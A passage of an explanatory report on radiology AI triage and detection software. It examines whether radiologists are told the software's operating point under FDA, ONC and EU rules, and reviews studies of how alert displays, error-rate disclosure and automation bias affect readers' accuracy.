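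The summary doesn't show which operating point any hospital uses, or whether the radiologists there know it. A department might announce the setting at a meeting or include it in the training slides, so none of this is evidence that hospitals withhold it from their radiologists. But a radiologist who wants to find out has to ask, which requires knowing that there is a setting to ask about.

### The special controls

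Section 892.2080 lists what the labelling of triage software must contain:

- the patient population
- the intended user and the training that user needs
- situations in which the software may fail
- compatible scanners and imaging protocols
- operating instructions
- a detailed summary of the performance testing

The testing summary has to include the accuracy of the underlying algorithm, with its statistical uncertainty and results for relevant subgroups. The regulation doesn't mention thresholds or operating points, so a developer whose software has five settings must disclose its accuracy, but the rule doesn't specify at which setting. The purchaser gets the accuracy figures, but the rule doesn't require the hospital to pass anything on.

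The rule for software that both detects and diagnoses findings, section 892.2090, is stricter. It requires the labelling to explain how the user should interpret the output, and to describe any training materials meant to make users "fully aware of how to interpret and apply the device output". That wording could be read as requiring makers to disclose the operating point, since it's hard to see how a radiologist could fully understand a flag without some idea of how often it is wrong, but the regulation doesn't spell this out. Another rule, added by the FDA in June 2026, covers a class of radiology device whose makers may update the algorithm under a plan agreed in advance. It requires them to describe how users will learn of each change.

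The FDA sometimes writes rules with the individual user in mind. It presumably asks less of triage software because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If an alert only changes the reading order, the radiologist doesn't need to know the software's error rate to make a diagnosis.

A manufacturer might also worry that stating the error rate would take its product outside the triage category. Section 892.2080 doesn't forbid it, but the FDA's *Product Classification* describes triage software as providing nothing from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. The objection seems weak, because the operating point describes the software rather than a particular patient's scan, and stating it wouldn't direct anyone's attention to a location in the image. Still, a cautious company could reasonably prefer to keep anything that resembles a probability off the alert.

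### The 2022 letter on stroke software

The argument that readers don't need the error rate depends on people using triage software only for triage. In April 2022 the FDA warned that some might not, in a letter to health care providers titled *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The letter is about software that looks for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, a common cause of stroke. The FDA wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not be aware of what the software was for.

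In the letter, the FDA reminded providers that the software only flags suspected blockages and can't rule one out, so a scan with no flag may still show one. The software doesn't replace a reading by an imaging physician, and the FDA warned that using it for diagnosis could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, and to injury or death. Some products may also not cover every artery in the brain, and the FDA told providers who were unsure to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer. A doctor unaware of that limit could be reassured by the absence of an alert about an artery the software hadn't examined.

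The FDA didn't say how many providers had misunderstood or report any harm to patients, so the letter is weak evidence about the size of the problem. It is better evidence that manuals don't always inform doctors, because the labelling rule for triage software was more than two years old by then and the FDA still thought it necessary to tell doctors directly what these products do. Doctors who haven't learned from the labelling that a product is only for triage probably haven't learned its operating point there either.

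The letter doesn't mention operating points. Readers learn that the software can miss a blockage, but not how often, or that the miss rate may depend on a setting at their own hospital. The FDA cautioned that performance in practice may not match the results companies submit before clearance. In July 2023 it added a reference to a study of real-world performance and left its recommendations unchanged.

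### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on submissions and labelling, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, would close much of this gap. Its definition of users includes the administrators and others who decide how to deploy a product, as well as the person who interprets the output. For products with adjustable settings, such as alert thresholds, the FDA asks developers to explain who makes decisions about the settings and what training those people need.

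The draft also recommends that, if a hospital can configure the operating point, the labelling should explain how end users can "discern the operating point the device is currently operating at". The table compares this and the related recommendations with Aidoc's public summary, which dates from four months after the draft.

| FDA recommendation | Aidoc's public summary |
|---|---|
| Performance at each operating point | Sensitivity and specificity for all five |
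| Subgroup results at each operating point | None |
| How the developer selected the points | Stated briefly |
| Who can change the setting, and whether it applies to a patient, a site or a network | Not stated |
| When a different setting is appropriate | Not stated |
| How end users can tell which setting is active | Not stated |

The comparison is a little unfair to Aidoc, which may have covered every item in its submission and labelling. The FDA wrote these recommendations for those documents, not for the public summary.

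Even in final form, the guidance wouldn't require anyone to show radiologists the setting, because FDA guidance is not binding. A developer could also follow the recommendation by adding a sentence to the manual about which menu to open, since labelling under US law includes any written, printed or graphic matter on a product or accompanying it. The FDA does encourage developers to use the screen, so that people get important information at the right time and in the right place. It also suggests, but doesn't require, a model card, which is a short standard summary of what a product is for and how well it performs.

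In October 2026, nearly two years after publication, the document was still a draft, marked "not for implementation". Two large trade associations had objected that it partly duplicated existing FDA guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025). For fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, which is for documents it will publish if resources permit. In October 2026, it moved the guidance to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

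### The health-record rule and its repeal

One US rule did require disclosure to the software's users, although it probably covered little radiology AI. Hospitals need federally certified health-record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, the makers of that software had to give users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool it included, such as one that warns of sepsis. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary on the rule's repeal, these included who built and paid for the tool, its known risks and limits, the data it learned from, and how well it performed.

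Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified health IT. It would usually not have covered a triage product that a hospital bought from an imaging AI company and ran in that company's own application. The attributes also described the tool in general, so a doctor could have learned from them how accurate a product was in testing, but not which setting the hospital had chosen.

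The requirement is about to end. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the AI disclosures, which the agency calls model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the rule as much reduced from the proposal, and ONC removed only 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December 2026, except for a few amendments that start on 1 January 2027.

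### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer to requiring that the reader know the setting. It classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is the case for most radiology AI. Under Article 13, the developer must supply instructions that include the product's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and whatever the user needs to interpret the output. The instructions go to the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the product under its own authority, which in radiology is normally the hospital.

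Two other articles concern the people who work with the software. Article 14 requires developers to design a product so that those overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. No article mentions the operating point. The hospital is clearly entitled to accuracy figures, and there is a good argument that a radiologist who oversees the software needs to know the operating point to interpret a flag correctly. But a hospital could argue that general training is enough.

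Regulators haven't had to decide, because these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed applies them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. In the meantime, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the instructions for use to state a product's performance characteristics. Like the American special controls, this requirement only ensures that the information reaches the purchaser.

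### Voluntary schemes and the dispute over disclosure

Radiology societies have asked vendors to disclose more. The American College of Radiology runs a voluntary programme called Transparent-AI, in which companies share details of how they trained and tested their products. Five societies, including the American college and the European Society of Radiology, published joint advice in 2024 on buying, installing and monitoring AI. The programme and the advice are most useful to a department that is choosing a product, and neither requires a hospital to tell its radiologists which setting it uses.

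Companies object to more disclosure rules partly because of the paperwork. Device makers complained of duplication, and the EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record companies, welcomed a number of the changes in HTI-5, though it didn't single out the model cards. The law firm Reed Smith's analysis, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, reports that ONC argued for removing the cards because nobody had demonstrated their clinical utility. ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Disclosure can also mislead. If every alert from the embolism software showed its PPV of 74.8%, radiologists would be badly misinformed at a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, because the PPV there would be about 34%.

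Critics reply that these rules were already limited. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* describes the model cards as narrow in scope but among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. The objection about clinical utility is fair, but it applies more to a list of 31 attributes that few doctors would open during a shift than to a single item like the operating point. Duplication is also a weak objection to disclosing the operating point, since the special controls don't require it. Calculating PPV from the hospital's own prevalence would avoid misleading figures, as would showing only the setting's name, sensitivity and specificity. Aidoc has already published these for all five operating points, so displaying them would take little effort and reveal no secrets.

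## What the radiologist sees on screen, and whether error rates help

What a radiologist can infer about the threshold depends on how the AI's result appears on screen. An alert shows only that the score reached the threshold. A number, a risk category or a heat map gives more detail, but the radiologist has to know what it means. Researchers have proposed adding error rates to the display, and a few experiments have examined what readers do when they know the AI makes mistakes.

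### Alerts, scores and heat maps

| What appears | What the reader can tell | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Alert or mark | The score reached the threshold | Where the threshold is, and how far above it the score was |
| Number | How the scan ranks against others scored by the same software | Which scores count as positive |
| Risk category | Which band the score falls in | Where the bands begin and end |
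| Heat map | Which parts of the image look suspicious to the software | Where the colouring starts |
| Nothing | Very little | Whether the software analysed the scan at all |

The chest X-ray system tested in Munich has a default threshold of 0.145 for fluid around the lung. If it showed only an alert, a scan that scored 0.15 would look the same as one that scored 0.95. Showing the score would distinguish the two scans, but a radiologist who saw 0.15 and didn't know the threshold might reasonably conclude that there was no fluid.

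Some detection aids mix these formats. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a screen on which the software had outlined an area on two views of the left breast, each with a suspicion score of 35%, and another area on the right with a score of 10%. The software evidently outlines areas with scores as low as 10%, but the reader can't tell whether it also scored another area at 8% and left it unmarked.

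Heat maps have a similar problem, because the score at which colour starts to appear is also a threshold. If the software rescales the colours to fit each image, the most suspicious spot turns red even on a scan with a very low overall score.

Marking the location also seems to help specialists less than other doctors. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors received diagnostic advice on chest X-rays with or without arrows pointing to the relevant area. The arrows made internal medicine and emergency doctors significantly more accurate, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Radiologists became more confident, but their accuracy improved only slightly, possibly by chance.

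### An empty screen

A scan may have no alert or mark because the software analysed it and scored it below the threshold. The scan may also never have reached the software, or the radiologist may have opened it before the result came back. Or the disease may be outside the software's scope. Some stroke products, for example, don't cover certain brain arteries.

These possibilities carry very different risks. Take the hypothetical product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at a clinic where 2% of scans show the disease. A scan that the software analysed and left unflagged has about a 0.2% chance of showing disease. A scan that it never analysed still has a 2% chance, nearly nine times as high. If 5% of scans never reach the software, they make up only about one in 18 of the scans without a flag, but they contain about a third of the disease in that group.

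The rule for older detection aids was that radiologists must not disregard a finding just because the software hadn't marked it. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, states this rule and explains that the software doesn't mark every suspicious area. The advice is sound but hard to follow if the software is usually right.

A status message such as "analysed, nothing flagged" would show that the software had run. But radiologists could also read it as an all-clear, and the FDA told doctors not to treat the output of stroke software that way. Adding the error rate might reduce that risk. For the hypothetical product, the message could state that about 1 in 440 unflagged scans shows the disease.

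### Risk categories

A program that shows the radiologist three risk levels instead of a yes or no still has two thresholds, and somebody has to decide which levels call for action. Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured how much depends on that decision, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. They ran the program Transpara on 26,693 digital mammography exams that radiologists had already read without AI. Transpara rated 58.2% of them low risk, 27.7% intermediate and 14% elevated.

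| | Radiologists | AI, if only "elevated" is positive | AI, if "intermediate" is positive too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | 58.6% |
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |

The AI's recall rate is hypothetical, because nobody called women back on its advice. It is the same as the alert rate, and it triples if "intermediate" results count as positive. In a smaller set of 4,824 exams with tomosynthesis, a form of 3D mammography, including those results raised the AI's rate from 12.1% to 31.9%, compared with 6.9% for the radiologists.

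The negative predictive value hardly changed between the two thresholds. For the digital mammograms, it was 99.8% at one and 99.9% at the other. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, but a buyer would learn almost nothing about the threshold from it because so few of the women had cancer.

The category names are misleading too, because an "intermediate" exam was somewhat less likely than average to show cancer. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false positives in the elevated category and 7,365 in the intermediate one. Together with the sensitivities and recall rates, these counts imply that cancer was present in about 3% of elevated exams, 0.4% of intermediate exams and 0.06% of low-risk exams, compared with about 0.6% of all exams.

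Chen and colleagues warn that recalls would rise markedly if radiologists felt obliged to recall every woman in the intermediate category. They add that automation bias could cause many unnecessary recalls even if radiologists recalled only some of these women. Their study doesn't show how often this would happen, because the radiologists never saw the categories.

### Six problems with bare scores

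A number avoids these labels, but Bernstein and colleagues list six reasons why a score on its own is hard to use:

1. Products have different scales, so a radiologist may meet several in one day, or even for one patient.
2. A software update can change what a score means.
3. Radiologists react differently to the same score. One might think that a 2 justifies a biopsy, while another waits for a 3.
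4. The same radiologist's interpretation of the scores changes with experience, and may lag behind changes in the software.
5. Radiologists don't know how the scores are distributed. A 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 could be common or rare among their patients, who may also differ from the patients in the training data.
6. Colour-coded scores depend on how people see colour. Red and green don't mean the same thing in every culture, and about 8% of men and 0.4% of women of European descent have red-green colour blindness. Monitors also vary and fade.

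Their paper is a commentary, and most of the list comes from general findings in psychology and statistics, not from observing radiologists using these products. The first and fifth problems are hard to dispute, but the third and fourth are predictions about behaviour that nobody seems to have measured for AI scores.

### Error rates for each score

To deal with these problems, Bernstein and colleagues want the screen to show the local FDR and FOR described earlier for each score. A hospital would first collect past scans with known outcomes, including scans of patients sent home with a normal result. It would then run the current software on all of them, treat each score in turn as the threshold, and count the resulting errors.

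The two rates depend on the score (in the paper's example, they are 98% and 0.24% for a score of 0.2), whereas the whole product has a single FDR at its installed threshold. Recalculating the two rates at a hospital after each update would deal with different scales, changing software and unfamiliar patients, but it wouldn't solve the problem with colours. Two radiologists could also still disagree about whether a 2% chance of cancer justifies a recall.

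In *A universal translator for AI scores*, Chung, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) calculated the rates for an open-source breast cancer program on 130,712 screening mammograms, 907 of which were positive. At the lowest threshold, the FDR was 99.27% and the FOR was 0.03%. At the highest, they were 60.98% and 0.65%. These rates imply that the lowest threshold flagged about 95% of the mammograms and the highest only around 150, of which roughly 60 were positive.

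Few hospitals have that many mammograms with known outcomes, and even in this set some estimates are based on very few cancers, such as about two for the FOR of 0.03%. If a hospital had 10,000 past mammograms below a given score and 24 turned out to be cancer, the FOR would be 0.24%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15% to 0.36%. That is probably precise enough for a radiologist, but the hospital would need much more data to show reliable differences between neighbouring scores.

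The FDR is also easy to misread. In the example, 2% of the women with a score of 0.2 or higher have cancer, but that group includes women who scored 0.9. If the risk rises steadily with the score, a woman who scored exactly 0.2 has between a 0.24% and a 2% chance of cancer, and a radiologist who applies the group's FDR to her will overestimate her risk.

An FDR of 98% could also lead radiologists to ignore the software altogether. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study of an older detection aid in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of its marks. Most of those rejections were presumably right, but a radiologist who dismisses nearly every mark will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

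Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that radiologists who see the two rates will agree more with each other and with their own earlier readings, and will make fewer errors, especially false positives. To test this, they suggest having radiologists read the same images twice, at least a few weeks apart, once with only the score and once with the score and both rates.

Nobody appears to have published such a test as of December 2026. The same group's *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots both rates against the share of mammograms that software could take off radiologists' hands, but it is a statistical analysis and did not test radiologists. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes research that showed the rates to mock jurors, but that research concerns blame for a missed finding, not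 how radiologists read images.

### Warning people about wrong marks

The published experiments on readers tested cruder kinds of disclosure. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) examined whether a warning makes people rely less on a detection aid. It reports three experiments at the University of Warwick, each with 40 people untrained in reading mammograms. Participants looked for masses that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms, and a red box marked where the simulated software flagged one. On images with a mass, the box was in the right place 60% of the time, in the wrong place 20%, and missing 20%. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

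In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancer. The other half read, in bold red type, that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning made no measurable difference. Both groups missed more masses when the box was in the wrong place than when it was in the right one, and both reported a mass on a clear image more often when a box appeared on it.

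The second experiment used a much blunter warning. It told one group to ignore the boxes, saying that they are often incorrect and that people rely on them and fail to search properly. The other group was told to use the boxes. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms on clear images. The evidence for both improvements was weak, because the data were only about twice as likely if the warning had an effect as if it had none. When the box was right, the warned group missed no more cancers than the other group.

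In the third experiment, Kunar and Watson reduced the share of images with a cancer from 50% to 10%. The same blunt warning again reduced false alarms, this time with stronger evidence, but it didn't reduce misses. This result is more relevant to screening, where fewer than 1% of mammograms may show cancer.

The warning was also more accurate in the third experiment. In the second, 45 of the 105 boxes (43%) were wrong, compared with 245 of 305 (80%) in the third, mainly because the third had many more clear images for the simulated software to mark. Participants read the same warning in both experiments and never saw either percentage.

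Kunar and Watson compared an instruction to ignore the boxes with an instruction to use them. They had no group without either instruction, so some of the difference could come from the encouragement rather than the warning. Participants in the second experiment also averaged less than two seconds per image, far less than a radiologist would take. A hospital can hardly buy a detection aid and then order its radiologists to ignore it. A milder warning is more realistic, but the milder warning failed when it was tested.

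### Radiologists who knew the AI's accuracy

A much larger experiment gave professional radiologists actual accuracy figures. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 of them read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists read some cases with the AI's probabilities for various findings and some without. The researchers also varied whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

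Before they began, the radiologists learned how the algorithm had been developed, how accurate it was for various findings, and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research. They also saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. This is probably more than most radiologists learn about a product they use at work.

The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. In response to the AI, the participants moved their probability estimates closer to its estimates, shrinking the average gap by 18.3%, but they were no more accurate on average. The clinical history, in contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

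The zero average conceals gains and losses. The radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how each radiologist combined the two sources:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log odds before seeing it

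The odds are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. Under probability theory, *b* and *d* should both be 1, and the likelihood ratio should count only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

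Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the AI's evidence were entirely new, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, a 50% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at a chance of about 30%.

The second mistake was that the radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading. Both are based on the same X-ray, so the same shadow often influences both. If the radiologist has already taken that shadow into account, the AI's prediction adds little. In this example, the estimate should then stay near 20%, but the radiologists would still move to 30%. This explains how they could underuse the AI in general and still be misled by it. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although they should usually have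 lowered them.

Distrust probably isn't the main reason for the low weight, because only 16% of respondents to a survey at the end thought the AI was inaccurate. Results varied between radiologists, and 48% improved with the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. A radiologist may need to know both the AI's error rate and their own to decide whether to believe the AI's reading or their own.

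Every radiologist in the experiment received the accuracy information, so we can't tell what difference it made. They might have done worse without it, but it clearly wasn't enough to make them combine the evidence correctly. The figures also described the algorithm's general performance rather than how often a given probability was wrong among these patients, which is the kind of figure Bernstein and colleagues want to show.

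### Other ways of informing readers

Other studies have varied how much readers know about the AI without giving them error rates for each score. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* had radiologists assess lung nodules on CT scans with AI assistance. It compared two introductory tutorials, and AI output with and without an explanation. Neither change significantly affected the radiologists' assessments.

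Explanations can even make matters worse. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on readers who received suggestions from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Better explanations lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. Good explanations apparently make both correct and incorrect suggestions more persuasive.

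A newer approach is to show how reliable the AI's result is for the particular scan. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system for mammography, which was presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference. The system had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether radiologists follow fewer of the AI's mistakes. The negative predictive value also means that about 5% of the negative results were wrong, so the test set must have contained far more cancer than a screening population does.

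Some studies withhold the error rates. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm to Differentiate Colon Carcinoma*, ten radiologists and trainees used an algorithm to tell colon cancer from acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. They saw its probability for each diagnosis but not its sensitivity or specificity. This makes sense for measuring the effect of the algorithm's advice, but it doesn't show whether the participants would have used that advice better if they had known how often it was wrong.

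### Which error rate to show

On this evidence, disclosure alone probably does little to improve reading. A mild warning had no effect on untrained readers, and detailed accuracy figures didn't stop radiologists from misusing the AI's probabilities. The only warning that changed behaviour came with an order to ignore the marks. However, no published experiment seems to have compared radiologists who knew the operating point with those who didn't, so the effect of knowing it is unknown.

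The Stanford X-rays also point to a limit of the FDR and FOR display. Both rates describe all scans with a given range of scores, regardless of how the radiologist reads each scan. They could help a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight, but they don't show how much the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen.

For that, a hospital would have to calculate separate error rates for scans that the radiologist had called normal and those called suspicious. In the Scottish screening study, for example, the software flagged some women after two radiologists had not recalled them, and 0.8% of those women had cancer. This number is more useful than the PPV of all flags to a radiologist who has judged a mammogram normal and then sees a flag, because the overall PPV includes the many cancers that radiologists find without help.

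## How the setting changes what radiologists find and miss

The threshold determines which scans the AI flags for the radiologist. It may also change how the radiologist reads, because people who see many false alarms respond to alarms differently from people who see few. Psychologists studied this effect in flight simulations and computer tasks long before anyone tested it on radiologists using modern AI.

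### Compliance and reliance

People can trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance is the tendency to act when the system gives an alarm, and reliance is the tendency to hold back as long as it gives none. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested the distinction, and Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), analysed what each response should depend on. A radiologist who complies looks closely at a flagged region or calls the patient back, while one who relies on the software searches less carefully when it flags nothing. Automation bias can be too much compliance or too much reliance.

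*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that a rational user would base compliance (acting on a flag) on the PPV, and reliance (trusting the absence of a flag) on the negative predictive value. False alarms lower the PPV and misses lower the negative predictive value. A high threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so radiologists should take flags seriously but keep searching when there is none. With a low threshold, they should doubt flags more and feel safer when there is none.

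Real users follow this only in part. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge for failures. Some worked without help, and others had an automated aid that announced failures aloud. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One version of the aid gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while another missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms. The table shows how often the students agreed with the aid.

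| What the aid did | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarm | – | 35% | – |
| Correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Missed failure | – | – | 5% |

Misses made the students trust the aid's silence less but did not weaken their response to its alarms. False alarms made them trust both the silence and the alarms less. Even while the aid was silent, students with the false-alarm version tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge although their aid never missed a failure. They were also worse than students with the miss-prone aid at telling failures from normal readings.

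Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared two thresholds more directly in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Their two aids were both 60% reliable, one with a low threshold that produced false alerts and the other with a high threshold that produced misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, the false alerts drew the pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks, an effect the theory predicts only for misses.

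Both studies used aids that made only one kind of error, but Wiczorek and colleagues tested aids that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red or green cue. The students followed the red cues about as often when 75% of the green cues were right as when 95% were. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, they stopped relying on the green cues, even though 90% of those were right. Like the radiologists in the Stanford chest X-ray experiment, they also generally gave the cues too little weight, and would have scored higher if they had followed every cue.

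If this result carried over to radiology, hardly anyone would rely on the absence of an AI alert. The default PPV of Aidoc's dissection software is about 25%, far below the 75% at which the students stopped trusting the green cue. But the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and those in Dixon's experiment also knew in advance which kind of error their aid made. Knowing this, they caught about 95% of the failures that the miss-prone aid overlooked. A radiologist may not know whether the software's threshold favors misses or false alarms, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more.

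### A formula for the reader's sensitivity

With a detection aid, the radiologist's overall sensitivity is a weighted average of how well they read two groups of diseased scans, those the AI flags and those it doesn't:

Reader sensitivity = *Se* × *D*(flagged) + (1 − *Se*) × *D*(unflagged)

*Se* is the sensitivity of the AI, and each *D* is the share of diseased scans in that group that the radiologist detects. Specificity works the same way. If *Sp* is the AI's specificity and each *C* is the share of healthy scans that the radiologist correctly clears:

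Reader specificity = *Sp* × *C*(unflagged) + (1 − *Sp*) × *C*(flagged)

Lowering the threshold raises *Se* but can also change both detection rates. Extra false flags may reduce radiologists' compliance and lower *D*(flagged). If the software is known for catching nearly everything, radiologists may rely on it more, and *D*(unflagged) may fall. The mix of cases also changes, because the software gave the newly flagged cancers fairly low scores. A developer who has tested the software only on its own knows *Se* and *Sp* but none of the four rates that depend on the reader.

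### Mammograms that the AI got wrong

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured some of these rates. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with Lunit's software, which marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

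The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It also falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy women.

| Mammograms | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women with false marks | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

A sensitivity of 71% without AI means finding 10 of 14 cancers, and 39% with AI means finding five or six. The typical reader therefore missed four or five cancers with AI that they would have found alone, a pattern consistent with excessive reliance on the AI.

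The rise in specificity is more surprising, because readers who complied with the false marks would have recalled more healthy women, not fewer. One possible explanation comes from the screen described in the previous section, which was from this study and showed two marks scored 35 and one scored 10 on a normal mammogram. According to AuntMinnie, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that mammogram without the AI, but only two did with the AI's marks on the screen. A score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman, since it is well below the threshold of about 80 at which Lunit's software matched radiologists in the Danish screening study.

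The readers' response therefore depended on both the software's threshold for displaying a mark and the reader's own threshold for taking the score seriously. The display threshold of 10 may be the vendor's default, since AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a program that displays lesion scores above 10 unless someone changes the setting.

When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' eyes settled on fewer spots per second (0.44 instead of 0.47). In one group of cases, they also looked at each spot slightly more briefly (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). AuntMinnie reports that this group was the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract says it was the false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes a passage from the paper that agrees with the abstract, describing "a quicker, more superficial review of FP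 prompts".

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane considers the eye-tracking data an explanation for the missed cancers. That claim seems too strong, because the rate of fixations fell by about 6%, while the typical reader found nearly 50% fewer of these cancers. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

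The study was a small pilot with one vendor's software, and its readers had little experience of reading with AI. The unaided round always came first, so any general change between rounds would look like an effect of the AI. If the readers had simply become less willing to recall women, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, as in the table. They would also have missed more of the 26 correctly marked cancers, so the results for those cancers help test this explanation.

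It's also hard to know whether the effect would be larger or smaller in clinical practice. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in screening. In an editorial on another eye-tracking study, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe points out that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. The AI was also wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, which should have made attentive readers suspicious of it. They might rely on it more in a clinic where it is nearly always right. According to Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns in an editorial that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance may overlook a change after a software update.

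### What a missing mark could cost

An AI with a sensitivity of 90% would leave 100 out of 1,000 cancers unmarked. If readers find 71% of the unmarked cancers when they read alone but only 39% when they read with the AI, they would find 39 of those 100 instead of 71, which would lower their overall sensitivity by 3.2 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because the 71% and 39% come from 14 hand-picked cancers.

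To make up for the loss, radiologists would have to find 32 more of the 900 cancers that the AI marks. If they find 85% of those cancers without AI, they would need to find 88.6% with it. This becomes harder as the AI's sensitivity falls.

| AI sensitivity | Cancers unmarked, per 1,000 | Fewer of these found with AI | Rise needed among marked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 16 | 1.7 points |
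| 90% | 100 | 32 | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 200 | 64 | 8.0 points |

Gains of this size are plausible. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on a prospective study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI significantly raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to a level similar to that of breast specialists. By the formula, both studies' results could hold for the same product, although Pesapane presents them as pointing in opposite directions. The product could make readers much worse at finding the few cancers it misses and still raise the total found, if it helps them enough with the rest.

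### One model at two thresholds

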